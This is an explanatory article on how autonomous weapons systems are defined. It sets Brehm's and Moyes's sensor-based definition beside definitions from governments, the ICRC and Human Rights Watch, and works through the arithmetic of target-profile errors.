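# Defining autonomous weapons by the absence of human evaluation of sensor data

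## What the definition says and where it comes from

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is, in the loosest sense, a weapon that finds and strikes targets by itself once people have put it into use. Diplomats have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, for most of that time without a shared definition. In November 2019 Maya Brehm, a researcher in the law of armed conflict, offered a short one in *Targeting people*, a policy note for Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of how states develop and use weapons. The defining feature of an AWS, in her account, is that no human evaluates what the weapon's sensors have detected before it applies force.

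The Smart 155 and the BONUS, two munitions for use against armoured vehicles, can strike without a person evaluating their sensor data. A commander might believe that enemy tanks are somewhere in a stretch of open country and decide to attack them. A crew fires the munition over the area. Its sensors scan the ground, and its electronics compare the readings with a stored profile of heat and shape typical of armoured fighting vehicles. When the readings match, the munition strikes their source. Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, cites these weapons in *Target profiles*, a discussion paper he wrote for the organisation in August 2019. The search is short; in an Article 36 podcast recorded in March 2021, Moyes spoke of existing weapons that scan a few hectares of ground for a few seconds.

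In this attack, people judged that there was something worth attacking and chose the weapon, the area and the moment of firing. Engineers had already written the profile. But nobody picked out the vehicle that the munition hit, fixed the exact place or time of the strike, or checked whether the heat reading came from a tank or from a farmer's lorry with a warm engine. There was reason to check, because according to the legal commentary that Moyes quotes, these munitions match heat and shape and do not distinguish military from civilian objects as such, and it was unclear how the stored profiles compared with those of ordinary civilian vehicles.

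### The wording of 2019

Brehm addressed her note to the states party to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons. Those states held informal expert meetings on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and in December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work. Brehm recounted this history in *Defending the Boundary* (2017), an earlier study for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights. The states proceed by consensus, so a few unwilling governments can hold up a text. They agreed on a characterization of LAWS only in September 2026.

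In 2019, then, Brehm had no common definition to lean on, and she gave that as her reason for supplying one. Her note for Article 36 concerns armed force in the conduct of hostilities during an armed conflict, where the people who plan or decide upon an attack do not stipulate the specific times and places at which force will fall. Equipment carries out their decision instead, "without human evaluation of the sensor data prior to force application". The definition breaks into five parts:

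1. People decide to attack. Their decision comes first, and everything the machine does carries it out.
2. Sensors acquire data about the world. Brehm mentions cameras and ultrasonic sensors; radar, infrared and sonar would serve as well.
3. Algorithms process the data and classify it according to profiles of targets that someone has encoded in advance.
4. Actuators, such as a gun or a warhead, apply force to the target. The force may be "kinetic or other", so the weapon need not fire a projectile.
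5. Nobody evaluates the sensor data before the force arrives.

Most of this list also fits weapons that hardly anyone calls autonomous. An armed drone carries sensors and missiles, its operators may rely on algorithms to sort the pictures, and its use follows a human decision to attack. Yet the definition excludes drones as Brehm described them in 2019, because human agents intervened before and during every application of force. Which weapons the definition covers depends mostly on the absence of human evaluation, so disputes about particular weapons will mostly concern that element.

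The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, learning, mobility or lethality, though readers might expect it to. Brehm wrote the note to argue for a ban on aiming AWS at people, but her definition does not require human targets. An interceptor that destroys only incoming rockets can count as an AWS, as can a gun that fires at soldiers. Police use falls outside the note's scope because of the setting, regardless of the machinery. This is also a working definition. Brehm says that her paper is "broadly concerned" with such uses of force and that she calls them AWS for simplicity. She is not proposing treaty language, which matters for any argument that rests on a single word of the definition.

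### Moyes's model of the process

Brehm's footnote to the definition cites a single source, *Target profiles*. Moyes begins that paper, written for Article 36, with what he calls the "sensor-analysis-force process". Sensors produce data on the outside world, a machine analyses the data, and if the result meets certain conditions, the system applies force at a specific time and place. Those conditions make up the target profile. The process runs inside an "envelope" of space and time, and no person engages with it while it runs. Moyes claims that this process underlies every conception of autonomous weapons in the international debate, including those of states that want to discuss only advanced future machines. He may well be right, since even an advanced weapon needs some way to get from sensing to applying force.

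The paper places the process within a wider classification of weapons, where Moyes draws the contrast that explains Brehm's remark about times and places. Some weapons apply force to a "where and when", such as ordinary shells that a gunner fires at a crossroads at noon, or unguided bombs dropped from an aircraft. A person has judged that the target will be at that place at that time, and the weapon needs no other information. It doesn't need a model of a tank, for example, so the target can be anything a person can locate. The intelligence may be wrong, the shell may fall short, and a computer may even do the aiming, but a human authority has determined that force should land at that place and time.

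Other weapons apply force to a "what". The commander supplies a description of the target, or more often accepts the one the manufacturer built in, and the weapon strikes whatever fits it within the envelope. Moyes lists naval mines, landmines, certain guided missiles, missile-defence systems and sensor-fuzed anti-armour weapons such as the two munitions above. These weapons appeal to militaries because they can hit things whose exact position nobody on their own side knows. But this also means that nobody knows exactly where and when the force will land, or what will be next to it. Moyes says that remarks by the researcher Heather Roff at a CCW expert meeting in April 2016 inspired parts of this typology.

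Two of Moyes's endnotes discuss borderline weapons that Moyes sets apart, and Brehm's definition needs both of its conditions to exclude them. The first are shells and bombs with a sensor that sets off the charge at the last moment. Nobody evaluates the sensor's data, but a person chose the trajectory, which makes the reading inevitable, so the weapon still strikes a "where and when". Brehm's definition excludes these weapons because someone stipulated the time and place. The second are missiles whose operator selects a particular radar signal and sends the missile after it. Nobody fixes the time and place of impact, but the definition excludes these missiles because a person has evaluated the sensor input and specified what the missile is to hit.

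The footnote shows that Brehm relied on this model, and her phrase about human evaluation closely follows his. The hardware in her definition goes back at least to 2017, when she described an AWS schematically as a weapon system with "sensors, algorithms and effectors", a formula she chose to avoid arguments about autonomy and AI. There she cited the US Defense Science Board, which in 2016 had sorted the technologies behind autonomous systems under "sense, think/decide, act, team". Her 2019 wording adds the open time and place of force and the express absence of human evaluation, both of which appear in *Target profiles*.

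The two texts differ in places. Moyes writes of "analysis" and includes the spring in a landmine that gives way under more than ten kilograms, whereas Brehm writes of "algorithms", a word that doesn't fit a spring well. She also requires "pre-encoded" profiles, while Moyes allows that a future system might construct its own. Read strictly, Brehm's definition would exclude such a system, though it would surely worry her more than a landmine. Since she cites Moyes's paper as her source, her terms are best read as broadly as his.

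The definition is deliberately broad. Moyes (2019), in *A structure for regulating ‘autonomy’ in weapons systems*, places all weapons that use sensors and target profiles to determine when and where to apply force in an outer category. Some kinds of functioning within it would be prohibited, and the rest would carry obligations to keep them under human control, so a weapon would not be unacceptable just because it belongs to the category. Moyes adds that the scheme doesn't require people to agree first on what autonomy is, and he presents it as fitting together with *Target profiles* and *Targeting people*.

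Article 36 has a stake in how these weapons are defined. It belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on them, and a wide category brings existing arsenals into a discussion that some governments would rather limit to future weapons. Moyes, writing for Article 36, calls a boundary based on how the systems function "neutral", in the sense that it describes how they work. The boundary does seem neutral in that sense, but he concedes in the same paper that any simplification of the subject is political because somebody has to choose it.

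### People and machines as one unit

Brehm applies the label AWS to "human-machine configurations", meaning arrangements of people, equipment and procedures. A configuration can change while the equipment stays the same, as with the Super aEgis II, a gun turret made by the South Korean company DoDaam. Brehm reported in 2017 that the turret stood in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas and was advertised as able to detect a person 3 kilometres away in daylight and 2.2 kilometres away at night. The original version had an automatic firing system, which concerned customers. In the practice Brehm described, a human operator unlocks the turret's ability to fire.

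Under this definition, two crews with identical turrets in a war can be classified differently. If one crew switches on automatic fire and leaves the turret to shoot at whatever fits its profile, the crew and turret together make up an AWS. If an operator in the other crew studies the camera image of the figure ahead, judges who it is, and only then lets the gun fire, that crew and turret are not an AWS. They would become one if the operator unlocked the gun at dusk and went to bed, because unlocking a weapon is not the same as evaluating what its sensors detect.

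Moyes notes that a boundary based on how a system functions can cover systems that sense from one platform, analyse on another and apply force from a third. It can also cover a weapon only some of the time, because users might instruct it to run the sensor-analysis-force process only during certain phases.

Brehm pointed out a problem with this way of drawing the line in 2017. When some components are intangible and others are spread over a wide area, she wrote, it is far from clear "where and when an AWS begins and ends". She saw this as a particular problem for the CCW, where deliberations tend to focus on weapons as material things. An inspector can count turrets, but would have to see the software settings and watch the crews at work to know which of them were AWS.

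The idea that autonomy belongs to an arrangement of people and machines has a history in the social sciences. In this debate it is most closely associated with Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who has spent decades studying how people work with machines. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for a CCW expert meeting, Suchman (2016) argued that autonomy is better understood as a capacity that "particular configurations of people and technologies" make possible than as a property of an individual human or machine. She had developed the argument with Jutta Weber in a book chapter, *Human–machine autonomies* (2016).

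In the 2017 study, Brehm took the phrase "human-machine configurations" from a chapter by Suchman and Weber. She put it in quotation marks, cited the chapter, and explained in the footnote that the concept of configuration draws attention to relations between human beings and machines. The 2019 note uses the same phrase without mentioning Suchman, though it is reasonable to suppose that Brehm still had the earlier source in mind. She did not adopt Suchman's definition of LAWS, which covers only weapons that select human targets.

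### The legal rules in the background

The definition takes the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and places certain duties of precaution on these people. Under IHL, one attack may include many separate applications of force, so a single human decision can cover several strikes. Brehm's note for Article 36 outlines the relevant rules.

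The rule of distinction allows attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their immunity only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and when in doubt, an attacker must presume that a person is a civilian. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and an attacker who discovers this during an attack must suspend or cancel it. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify their targets, and choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it.

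Nobody may attack people who are *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". This covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, is defenceless because of wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, or has clearly shown that they intend to surrender.

States must also determine, before any war, whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This duty comes from Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an article that shares its name with the organisation.

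All of these duties bind people, not munitions. The commander who fires a Smart 155 must therefore satisfy the rules before anyone has singled out a vehicle, based on what is known about the area and the weapon. Suppose a tank's crew climb out and raise their hands just after the munition has left the gun. A person studying the sensor image might notice and hold fire. But the tank would still match the munition's stored profile, because its engine is still warm and its outline has not changed.

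## Why "killer robots" and "fully autonomous weapons" have no shared definition

Brehm wrote of "autonomous weapons systems", but the public knows the subject by looser names. The philosopher Robert Sparrow titled a 2007 article "Killer Robots". In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, an international advocacy organisation, and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published the report *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. Its text mostly uses "fully autonomous weapons". Human Rights Watch later co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had 270 member organisations by 2025.

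Governments have never agreed on which weapons count as "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons". Some define them by what a weapon does without a person, others by how sophisticated it is or whether anybody still controls it. Governments also know that a definition might one day decide which of their own weapons are illegal. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects definitions that 12 states and international organisations used between 2012 and 2020, and some have almost nothing in common.

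### What the weapon does without a person

*Losing Humanity* sorted robotic weapons by the human's role in a "loop" of selecting a target and using force. With a human in the loop, the robot uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot selects and strikes targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the robot needs no human input. Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous" for out-of-the-loop robots and for supervised robots whose supervision was so limited that the person was out of the loop in practice. This definition was imprecise from the start because somebody has to judge whether an operator with, say, two seconds to react is really supervising the robot.

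The US military issued its own definition that month in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a directive that took effect on 21 November. It defines an AWS as any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A weapon qualifies even if its operators can override it, so the category includes supervised weapons that Human Rights Watch mostly left out. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* describes this definition as widely used in the international debate. In January 2023 the department replaced the directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which kept the definition almost word for word. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new version omits "human" before "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the definition still covers the same weapons.

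In 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in promoting IHL, described an AWS as any weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions". The ICRC defined these functions as selecting and attacking targets, with selecting including searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. This list addresses an ambiguity that Heather Roff, whose remarks influenced Moyes's typology, found in the American wording, where "select" might or might not include detection. If a person still has to detect the target, some important ethical and technical questions disappear. In the ICRC's 2021 restatement of its position, a person activates the weapon, and information from its sensors then triggers a strike on the basis of a generalized target profile. This is very close to Brehm's account.

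Among the governments, the Netherlands came closest to Brehm. Its 2017 definition covers weapons that, once a human has decided to deploy them, select and engage targets "matching certain predefined criteria" without human intervention. Unlike Brehm's, it also requires that people deploy the weapon on the understanding that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. Switzerland's definition is broader, covering weapons that partly or fully replace a human in tasks that IHL governs, especially in targeting.

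Human Rights Watch has also changed its wording. Its report *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines AWS as weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. The organisation cites Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun, both defences against incoming missiles, as systems with some autonomy that have existed for years.

### Intelligence, learning and the loss of control

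The United Kingdom set a much higher standard in a 2016 statement to the CCW, which described a fully autonomous LAWS as one that can understand and apply "higher level intent and direction". Such a system would understand what a commander wants and why, and choose or abort its actions accordingly. If a commander told it to keep a road open for a convoy, it would have to determine whether an attack was needed at all. The Smart 155, which compares heat and shape with a stored profile, falls far short of this standard.

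*Target profiles*, Moyes's paper for Article 36, quotes an early German proposal about systems that assess a changing situation without reference to predefined goals and then decide how to respond. Moyes takes this to mean, in effect, that only weapons that generate their own target profiles deserve attention. By 2020 Germany emphasized control instead, and defined LAWS as weapons that "completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their employment".

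France described lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as both outside human control and technically sophisticated. In 2016 it said that LAWS did not yet exist, and that they would be mobile weapons with no communication or control link to the military chain of command. It also said they would most likely learn for themselves, because nobody could program every battlefield situation in advance.

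China's 2018 position paper listed five basic characteristics of LAWS:

- enough destructive power to be lethal;
- no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- no way to terminate the device once it has started;
- killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- learning from its environment in ways that exceed human expectations.

A weapon would need all five to meet the definition. The Chinese military had used a far wider definition in 2011, covering any weapon that used AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The two texts had different purposes, but it is still striking that the one for diplomats covers so much less than the one for soldiers.

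Of these texts, only the American directive is clearly in force in the ordinary sense, because its definition determines which weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. Even that wording may be out of date. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that fell in early September. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the directive rather than rewriting it.

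The other texts are statements of position, so nobody has to repeal one before issuing another. Taddeo and Blanchard point out that the UK adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system without withdrawing its own definitions from 2016 and 2018, although they set different requirements.

Three cases show how much the definitions differ. The first is a naval mine that lies on the seabed and explodes when its sensors detect a ship. The second is a missile-defence gun on its automatic setting, with a crew that watches and can stop it. The third is an imaginary robot that loses contact with the commander who sent it out, then works out what the commander would want, chooses human targets by its own standards, and learns as it goes. The entries in the table come from applying each definition's wording and are not official rulings.

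| Definition | Naval mine | Missile-defence gun | Self-directing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Doubtful: hardly a robot | No, if the supervision is real | Yes |
| ICRC, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK, 2016 | No | No | Yes |
| France, 2016 | No: it does not move or learn | No: the crew answers to the chain of command | Yes |
| Netherlands, 2017 | Yes | No: the crew can stop it | No: its criteria are not predefined |
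| China, 2018 | No: it does not learn | No: the crew can stop it | Only if it also kills regardless of circumstances |
| Brehm, 2019 | Yes | Yes, if nobody evaluates the sensor data | Yes, if "pre-encoded" is read broadly |
| Germany, 2020 | No: people decide to lay it | No: people switch it on | No: a commander sent it out |
| US, 2023 | No: the directive exempts mines | Yes | Yes |

The German row depends on a strict reading of "employment" as the decision to put the weapon to use. If the word means each use of force, the robot qualifies, and the mine probably does too. The Dutch definition gives the oddest result, since it covers the mine but not the robot, which most people would fear more. Brehm's text would give the same result if one applied the word "pre-encoded" strictly.

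### What the 12 official definitions have in common

The researchers Taddeo and Blanchard compared the 12 definitions to find recurring features and build a better definition from them. They found four features: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human intervention and control, and the purpose of using the weapon. The definitions treat these features very unevenly. Only France and China mention learning, and Canada, Israel, Germany and the UK state no specific purpose. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, none of the definitions sets out which steps in the targeting process pass to the machine.

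The figure of 12 is slightly too high. Norway said it had not settled on a legal definition, and Canada has no official one. NATO was defining autonomous systems in general, including those that are not weapons. Israel mainly objected to saying that LAWS "decide" anything, because in its view humans always make the decisions and the weapons are the subject of those decisions. The collection shows what governments had put on paper by 2020, but a feature common to its entries is not evidence that governments had agreed to anything.

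The most useful part of the analysis is its distinction between autonomy and control. A person can still supervise and limit a machine that is able to work without one. France and Germany define autonomous weapons as lacking human control, which makes it hard to ask how much control people should have over a particular autonomous weapon. The American definition avoids this problem by including weapons under human supervision.

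Taddeo and Blanchard then offer a definition they call value-neutral. In shortened form, it says an AWS is an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to pursue goals in a changing environment without another agent's direct intervention. People deploy it to exert kinetic force, and it can identify, select "or" attack a target by itself. Read literally, that "or" would include a drone whose software identifies targets while a person decides on every shot, which can hardly be the intention. The definition also excludes landmines, on the ground that a mine only reacts to a trigger and pursues no goal. Moyes, however, treats landmines as a simple case of the process that makes autonomous weapons worrying, so a definition that excludes them takes a side and can't be neutral in the sense the debate needs.

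### What goes wrong with the popular names

"Killer robots" brings to mind a humanoid machine. Elizabeth Minor, an adviser to Article 36, said in the Article 36 podcast of March 2021 that in states' discussions, conceptions of the subject ranged from something like the Terminator to automatic weapons in general. A reader who pictures a humanoid machine will not think of an artillery shell with an infrared sensor or a metal case on the seabed.

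The word "killer" is also misleading because many of these weapons aim at objects. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets may never kill anyone. The US directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, kinetic or non-kinetic, and Taddeo and Blanchard treat lethal weapons as a subset of AWS. Diplomats still put "lethal" in the name LAWS, which caused a separate dispute. Bächle and Bareis (2022) observe that people sometimes add the word to stress how severe the consequences could be, often without making clear which technologies they mean.

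Users of the term "fully autonomous" disagree about what "fully" means. Human Rights Watch used the term in 2012 for weapons that lack effective supervision. The UK used it for weapons that understand intent, and France for weapons whose link to the chain of command is broken. Norway used it in 2017 for weapons that search for, identify and attack targets without an operator intervening, but exempted highly automatic weapons already in use, reasoning that they operate within tight limits of space and time. Under Norway's test, the same mechanism might count as fully autonomous if it ran for a week instead of a few seconds.

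No measurement would settle which definition is right. In the chair's summary of the 2018 GGE discussions, as reproduced by Taddeo and Blanchard, autonomy is a spectrum, and different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it. One system might navigate by itself but wait for a person to choose the target, while another might choose targets by itself from a fixed mounting. Neither is obviously more fully autonomous than the other.

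Taken strictly, "fully" can also exclude every weapon, because people design each one and put it into use. If any of those human decisions prevents full autonomy, even the imaginary robot in the table is not fully autonomous. The US military still uses such phrases. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes revised targeting doctrine as saying that future war may require "completely autonomous systems", but doesn't define the phrase. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Without a definition of "completely", it's hard to tell how far the two statements conflict.

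### Automatic or autonomous

Several governments would reserve "autonomous" for advanced machines and call simpler ones "automatic" or "automated". They usually base the distinction on predictability. In NATO's terms, an automated system follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, while an autonomous system decides how to reach a goal and may take an unpredictable course. The UK's 2018 definition adds that an autonomous unmanned aircraft's overall activity will be predictable even if its individual actions are not. France expected LAWS to be unpredictable because they would learn.

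The ICRC has said that no clear technical distinction exists between automated and autonomous systems, and the UK defence ministry conceded in 2018 that there is no universal agreement on the boundary between automation and autonomy. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that computer scientists do have a fairly clear distinction, between agents that only react to triggers and agents that act in pursuit of goals. That distinction may help an engineer classify the software, but it is less useful to a commander because a heat-seeking munition can fit either description. Its electronics react to a pattern of readings, and its users would say that its goal is to destroy tanks.

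Predictability is also a weak test because it depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. A pressure mine reliably follows a very simple rule, yet the soldier who lays it cannot predict who will step on it, or when. Moyes makes the related point that governments apply both labels to weapons that run the same process from sensor to force. He thinks proponents of the distinction are trying to subdivide a category they have not first described. He still considers predictability important, because a weapon is harder to control when its user cannot anticipate what it will strike. Differences in predictability can therefore be a good reason to regulate one weapon more strictly than another, but they do not determine whether a weapon belongs to the subject.

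### Why governments prefer narrow or broad definitions

Moyes suggests that much of this is political. He writes that some states are likely wary of a wide definition because a later treaty might then cover weapons they already own. Others fear that a definition limited to futuristic machines will shield present technology from criticism. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research had already given a similar warning, that both proponents and opponents of AWS would seek definitions that served their aims.

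Motives are hard to prove from the wording of a definition, but the British government has been fairly open about its own. The Ministry of Defence argued in 2024 that definitions often underpin policymaking and could prompt legal instruments that restrict certain systems, which would pose some risk to national defence. Moyes had attributed much the same worry to states five years earlier.

The United States complicates the explanation because it has a large arsenal of weapons that select and engage targets, yet it uses one of the broadest definitions. It can do so because the directive does not ban the weapons that meet the definition. They generally need review by senior officials, but the department exempts several groups, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. Governments therefore probably fear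 the definition less than the rule that others want to attach to it.

Governments that prefer a narrow definition have good reasons beyond self-interest. Armed forces have used missile-defence systems for years, and Moyes himself accepts that states have not regarded certain anti-missile systems as excessively problematic, despite some problematic incidents. Germany says that armed forces can use AI and autonomy in full compliance with international law. An officer who has lawfully operated a ship's defensive gun might reasonably object to classing it with a machine that hunts people. If that category becomes stigmatised, the navy could lose a weapon that protects its crew.

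This record has some value as evidence, but it comes from narrow conditions. As Human Rights Watch points out in its 2025 report, existing systems have had limits on their targets, duration, area of operation and environment. A gun's safe use against missiles over open sea for a few minutes is little evidence of how the same process would perform over a town for a month. A functional definition covers both uses and leaves it to the rules to treat them differently.

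Supporters of narrow definitions can also argue that a ban must be precise, because governments need to know which weapons to scrap and soldiers need to know which ones they may not fire. That is fair, and phrases like "select and engage" don't entirely meet this demand, as Roff's criticism showed. But the narrow definitions do worse. An inspector could ask whether a weapon needs an operator's action before each strike, but it is much less clear how the inspector would establish that a weapon "understands" a commander's intent. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air University, traces the British wording back to 2011 and objects that it seems to require a self-awareness close to general artificial intelligence. Taddeo and Blanchard wrote in 2022 that AI systems lacked such capabilities and were very unlikely to gain them. That forecast looks less safe now that AI agents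 can carry out broad written instructions over many steps, and people disagree about whether this is understanding. The British definition could therefore go from covering no weapons to covering many, with no agreed way to tell when that had happened.

Article 36 and Human Rights Watch answer that a ban can cover fewer weapons than the definition does. Both would mainly ban weapons that target people and weapons that nobody can meaningfully control. This should partly reassure a government with missile-defence guns, but their approach would still place legal obligations on the use of those guns. Governments that want no new obligations therefore have reason to resist the broad definition, even when nobody proposes to ban their weapons.

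### Whether negotiators need a definition first

Some governments have said the lack of a definition makes the talks harder. Minor replied in the podcast that this was "not really a problem" at that stage. She said that making definitions is political work and belongs in treaty negotiations. Until then a broad boundary, such as sensor-based targeting, is enough.

The early years of the Geneva talks give her some support. In 2014 many speakers thought a definition premature, but they already named the ability to select and engage a target without human intervention as a relevant feature. In 2017 some participants encouraged developing a working definition that would not settle in advance which weapons future rules might cover, while others thought even this premature or unhelpful. By 2019 the GGE had agreed that the role of autonomous functions in identifying, selecting or engaging a target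 was an essential characteristic of the weapons under discussion, so delegates had made progress on the substance without a definition. They took seven more years to agree on a characterization, though the consensus rule may explain much of that delay.

Earlier weapons treaties differ in whether a definition came before the negotiations. The states that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 could start from a definition in the CCW, which covered mines designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. For cluster munitions, a group of governments first committed themselves, in Oslo in February 2007, to ban those that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians, and then settled which munitions the ban covered during the negotiations that ended in 2008. The cluster munitions precedent supports Minor's position, at least where the participants want a treaty and only have to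 work out its limits.

Her argument is much weaker when governments make promises before they negotiate. Taddeo and Blanchard cite a count of 30 states that had endorsed a pre-emptive ban on AWS by August 2020, and ask how anyone could identify the weapons to be banned. Their main example is China, which supported a ban on the use of LAWS but defined them so narrowly that it could go on developing weapons with lower levels of autonomy. The UK likewise said it had no plans to develop or acquire the weapons it had defined. Article 36 objected that such a statement could appear progressive without constraining increasingly autonomous British weapons.

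## How sensors and algorithms turn an object into a target

These weapons all use what Moyes calls the sensor-analysis-force process, though governments give them different names. The sensor may measure pressure, heat, a radar echo, sound or light. A processor, or something much simpler, picks out relevant features, such as the outline of a warm patch or the pitch of an engine, and compares them with the target profile. If the two match, the weapon can apply force.

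Moyes adds a qualification in *Target profiles*, his paper for Article 36: a match leads to force only "if other system conditions allow it". The rule fits on one line:

The weapon may apply force when *s* ∈ *P* and *C* holds.

Here *s* is the sensor reading, and *P* is the profile, treated as the set of all readings that count as a match. *C* stands for the remaining conditions, such as whether a crew has armed the weapon and whether it is within a set area or time limit. Moyes's definition of a profile can include some conditions that no sensor measures, but putting them in *C* makes the errors easier to follow. The rule has no term for tanks or soldiers. In Moyes's account, the weapon attacks the source of a pattern of sensor data, which may not be what its users had in mind.

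### A spring can be an algorithm

The simplest profile in Moyes's paper for Article 36 is that of a landmine with a 10-kilogram spring. The pressure plate is the sensor, the spring does the analysis, and the profile, *P*, is every load above 10 kilograms. If an engineer replaced the spring with an electronic scale and one line of code, the mine would strike the same things.

An anti-vehicle mine is meant for a very different target, but it can use the same mechanism with a larger charge and a higher trigger weight, 150 kilograms in Moyes's example. The treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine refers to a person, but the mine's sensor detects only pressure, so soldiers, children, sheep and handcarts all fit the target profile if they are heavy enough.

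In 2001 the British organisation Landmine Action had sports scientists at Loughborough University check whether the 150-kilogram setting was safe for pedestrians. They found that a skipping child can easily exert more force than that on the ground. Hardly anybody weighs 150 kilograms, but the plate measures force, which rises on landing. Moyes cites the finding in an endnote, which also quotes a 2003 Russian government paper claiming that modern mines of this kind could classify an object with a probability above 0.95. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which objects the engineers tested, and where.

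Moyes calls a target profile "only an approximation of intent", and this applies to every weapon in the category. The commander intends to hit enemy soldiers or tanks, but the weapon responds to anything that produces a sensor reading matching the profile.

### From heat and sound to a trained classifier

Better sensors let designers define narrower target profiles. The Smart 155 checks for both heat and shape, which should rule out bonfires and cold wrecks. Some torpedoes use sound. In his paper for Article 36, Moyes imagines a weapon programmed with the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which would match hardly anything else at sea. A weapon that strikes any hot vehicle engine has a far cruder profile. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, mentions speed and direction of travel as other features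 a profile can include.

Nobody can write a useful profile for a camera by hand, because the same lorry looks different from every angle and in every light. Developers instead train a classifier on a very large number of labelled images, from which it learns which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with which labels. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, described this method in *Zebra Trucks*, a 2026 report by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL).

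The trained classifier then gives each new image a score for each label, such as 0.87 for "military truck". Somebody has to set the threshold score for a match. If *f*(*s*) is the score for image *s* on a given label and *t* is the threshold, the profile consists of every image *s* for which *f*(*s*) ≥ *t*. The score looks like a probability but need not be one, so far fewer than 87% of the images that score 0.87 might show a military truck.

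Researchers often choose the threshold by a formula. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), a study of how a vehicle's appearance affects detection, took the value that gave the best F1 score on a separate set of validation images. F1 combines precision, the share of matches that are correct, with recall, the share of real targets that the detector finds:

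F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Giving precision and recall equal weight is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but a commander using a weapon might care much more about sparing a school bus than about missing one enemy truck. Whoever sets the detection threshold makes part of the decision about how to weigh these errors, perhaps years before anybody plans the attack.

### False matches and missed targets

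A false match occurs when a reading fits the profile but comes from something the commander did not intend to strike. A missed target is an intended target whose reading does not fit. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed targets, because some real trucks will score just below the new threshold. Lowering it has the opposite effect. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition by imaging radar, describes the engineers' aim as high detection rates with low false-alarm rates. A better sensor or classifier can improve both rates at once, which moving the threshold cannot do.

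In this invented example, an area contains 10 military vehicles and 200 civilian ones, and the weapon's sensors scan each vehicle once. The profile matches 95% of the military vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones. The expected number of matches is 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 for military vehicles and 200 × 0.02 = 4 for civilian vehicles. Civilian vehicles therefore make up 4 of the 13.5 expected matches, or about 30%, even though a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the weapon ignores 98% of civilian vehicles.

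In general, the civilian share is *N*<sub>c</sub>*q* / (*N*<sub>m</sub>*p* + *N*<sub>c</sub>*q*), where *N*<sub>m</sub> and *N*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of military and civilian vehicles and *p* and *q* are their match rates. The table changes one thing at a time, again with invented figures.

| Case | Military matches | Civilian matches | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.5 | 4 | 30% |
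| Stricter threshold (80% and 0.5%) | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| Looser threshold (99% and 10%) | 9.9 | 20 | 67% |
| Original threshold, 2,000 civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 40 | 81% |
| Original threshold, 5 civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1% |

The last two rows use the same weapon with the same settings and differ only in the surroundings, so a commander cannot learn from tests of the weapon alone what share of its matches will be civilian. In his paper for Article 36, Moyes makes this point about weapons that strike once, whose chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. The legal commentary he quotes on the Smart 155 and the BONUS likewise says that an attack in a desert full of military vehicles is more likely to be lawful than one in a populated area.

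A munition with one warhead can hit only one of the vehicles that match its target profile. If it encountered vehicles in random order and struck the first match, the chance of hitting a civilian one would again be roughly 30%. A larger area or a longer search would bring more vehicles past the sensor and so create more chances of error. Human spotters also make more mistakes in total when there are more civilian vehicles to misidentify, so this is not an argument against machines in particular. But it does mean that a commander needs to know about both the profile and the place, and machine learning makes knowledge of the profile harder to get.

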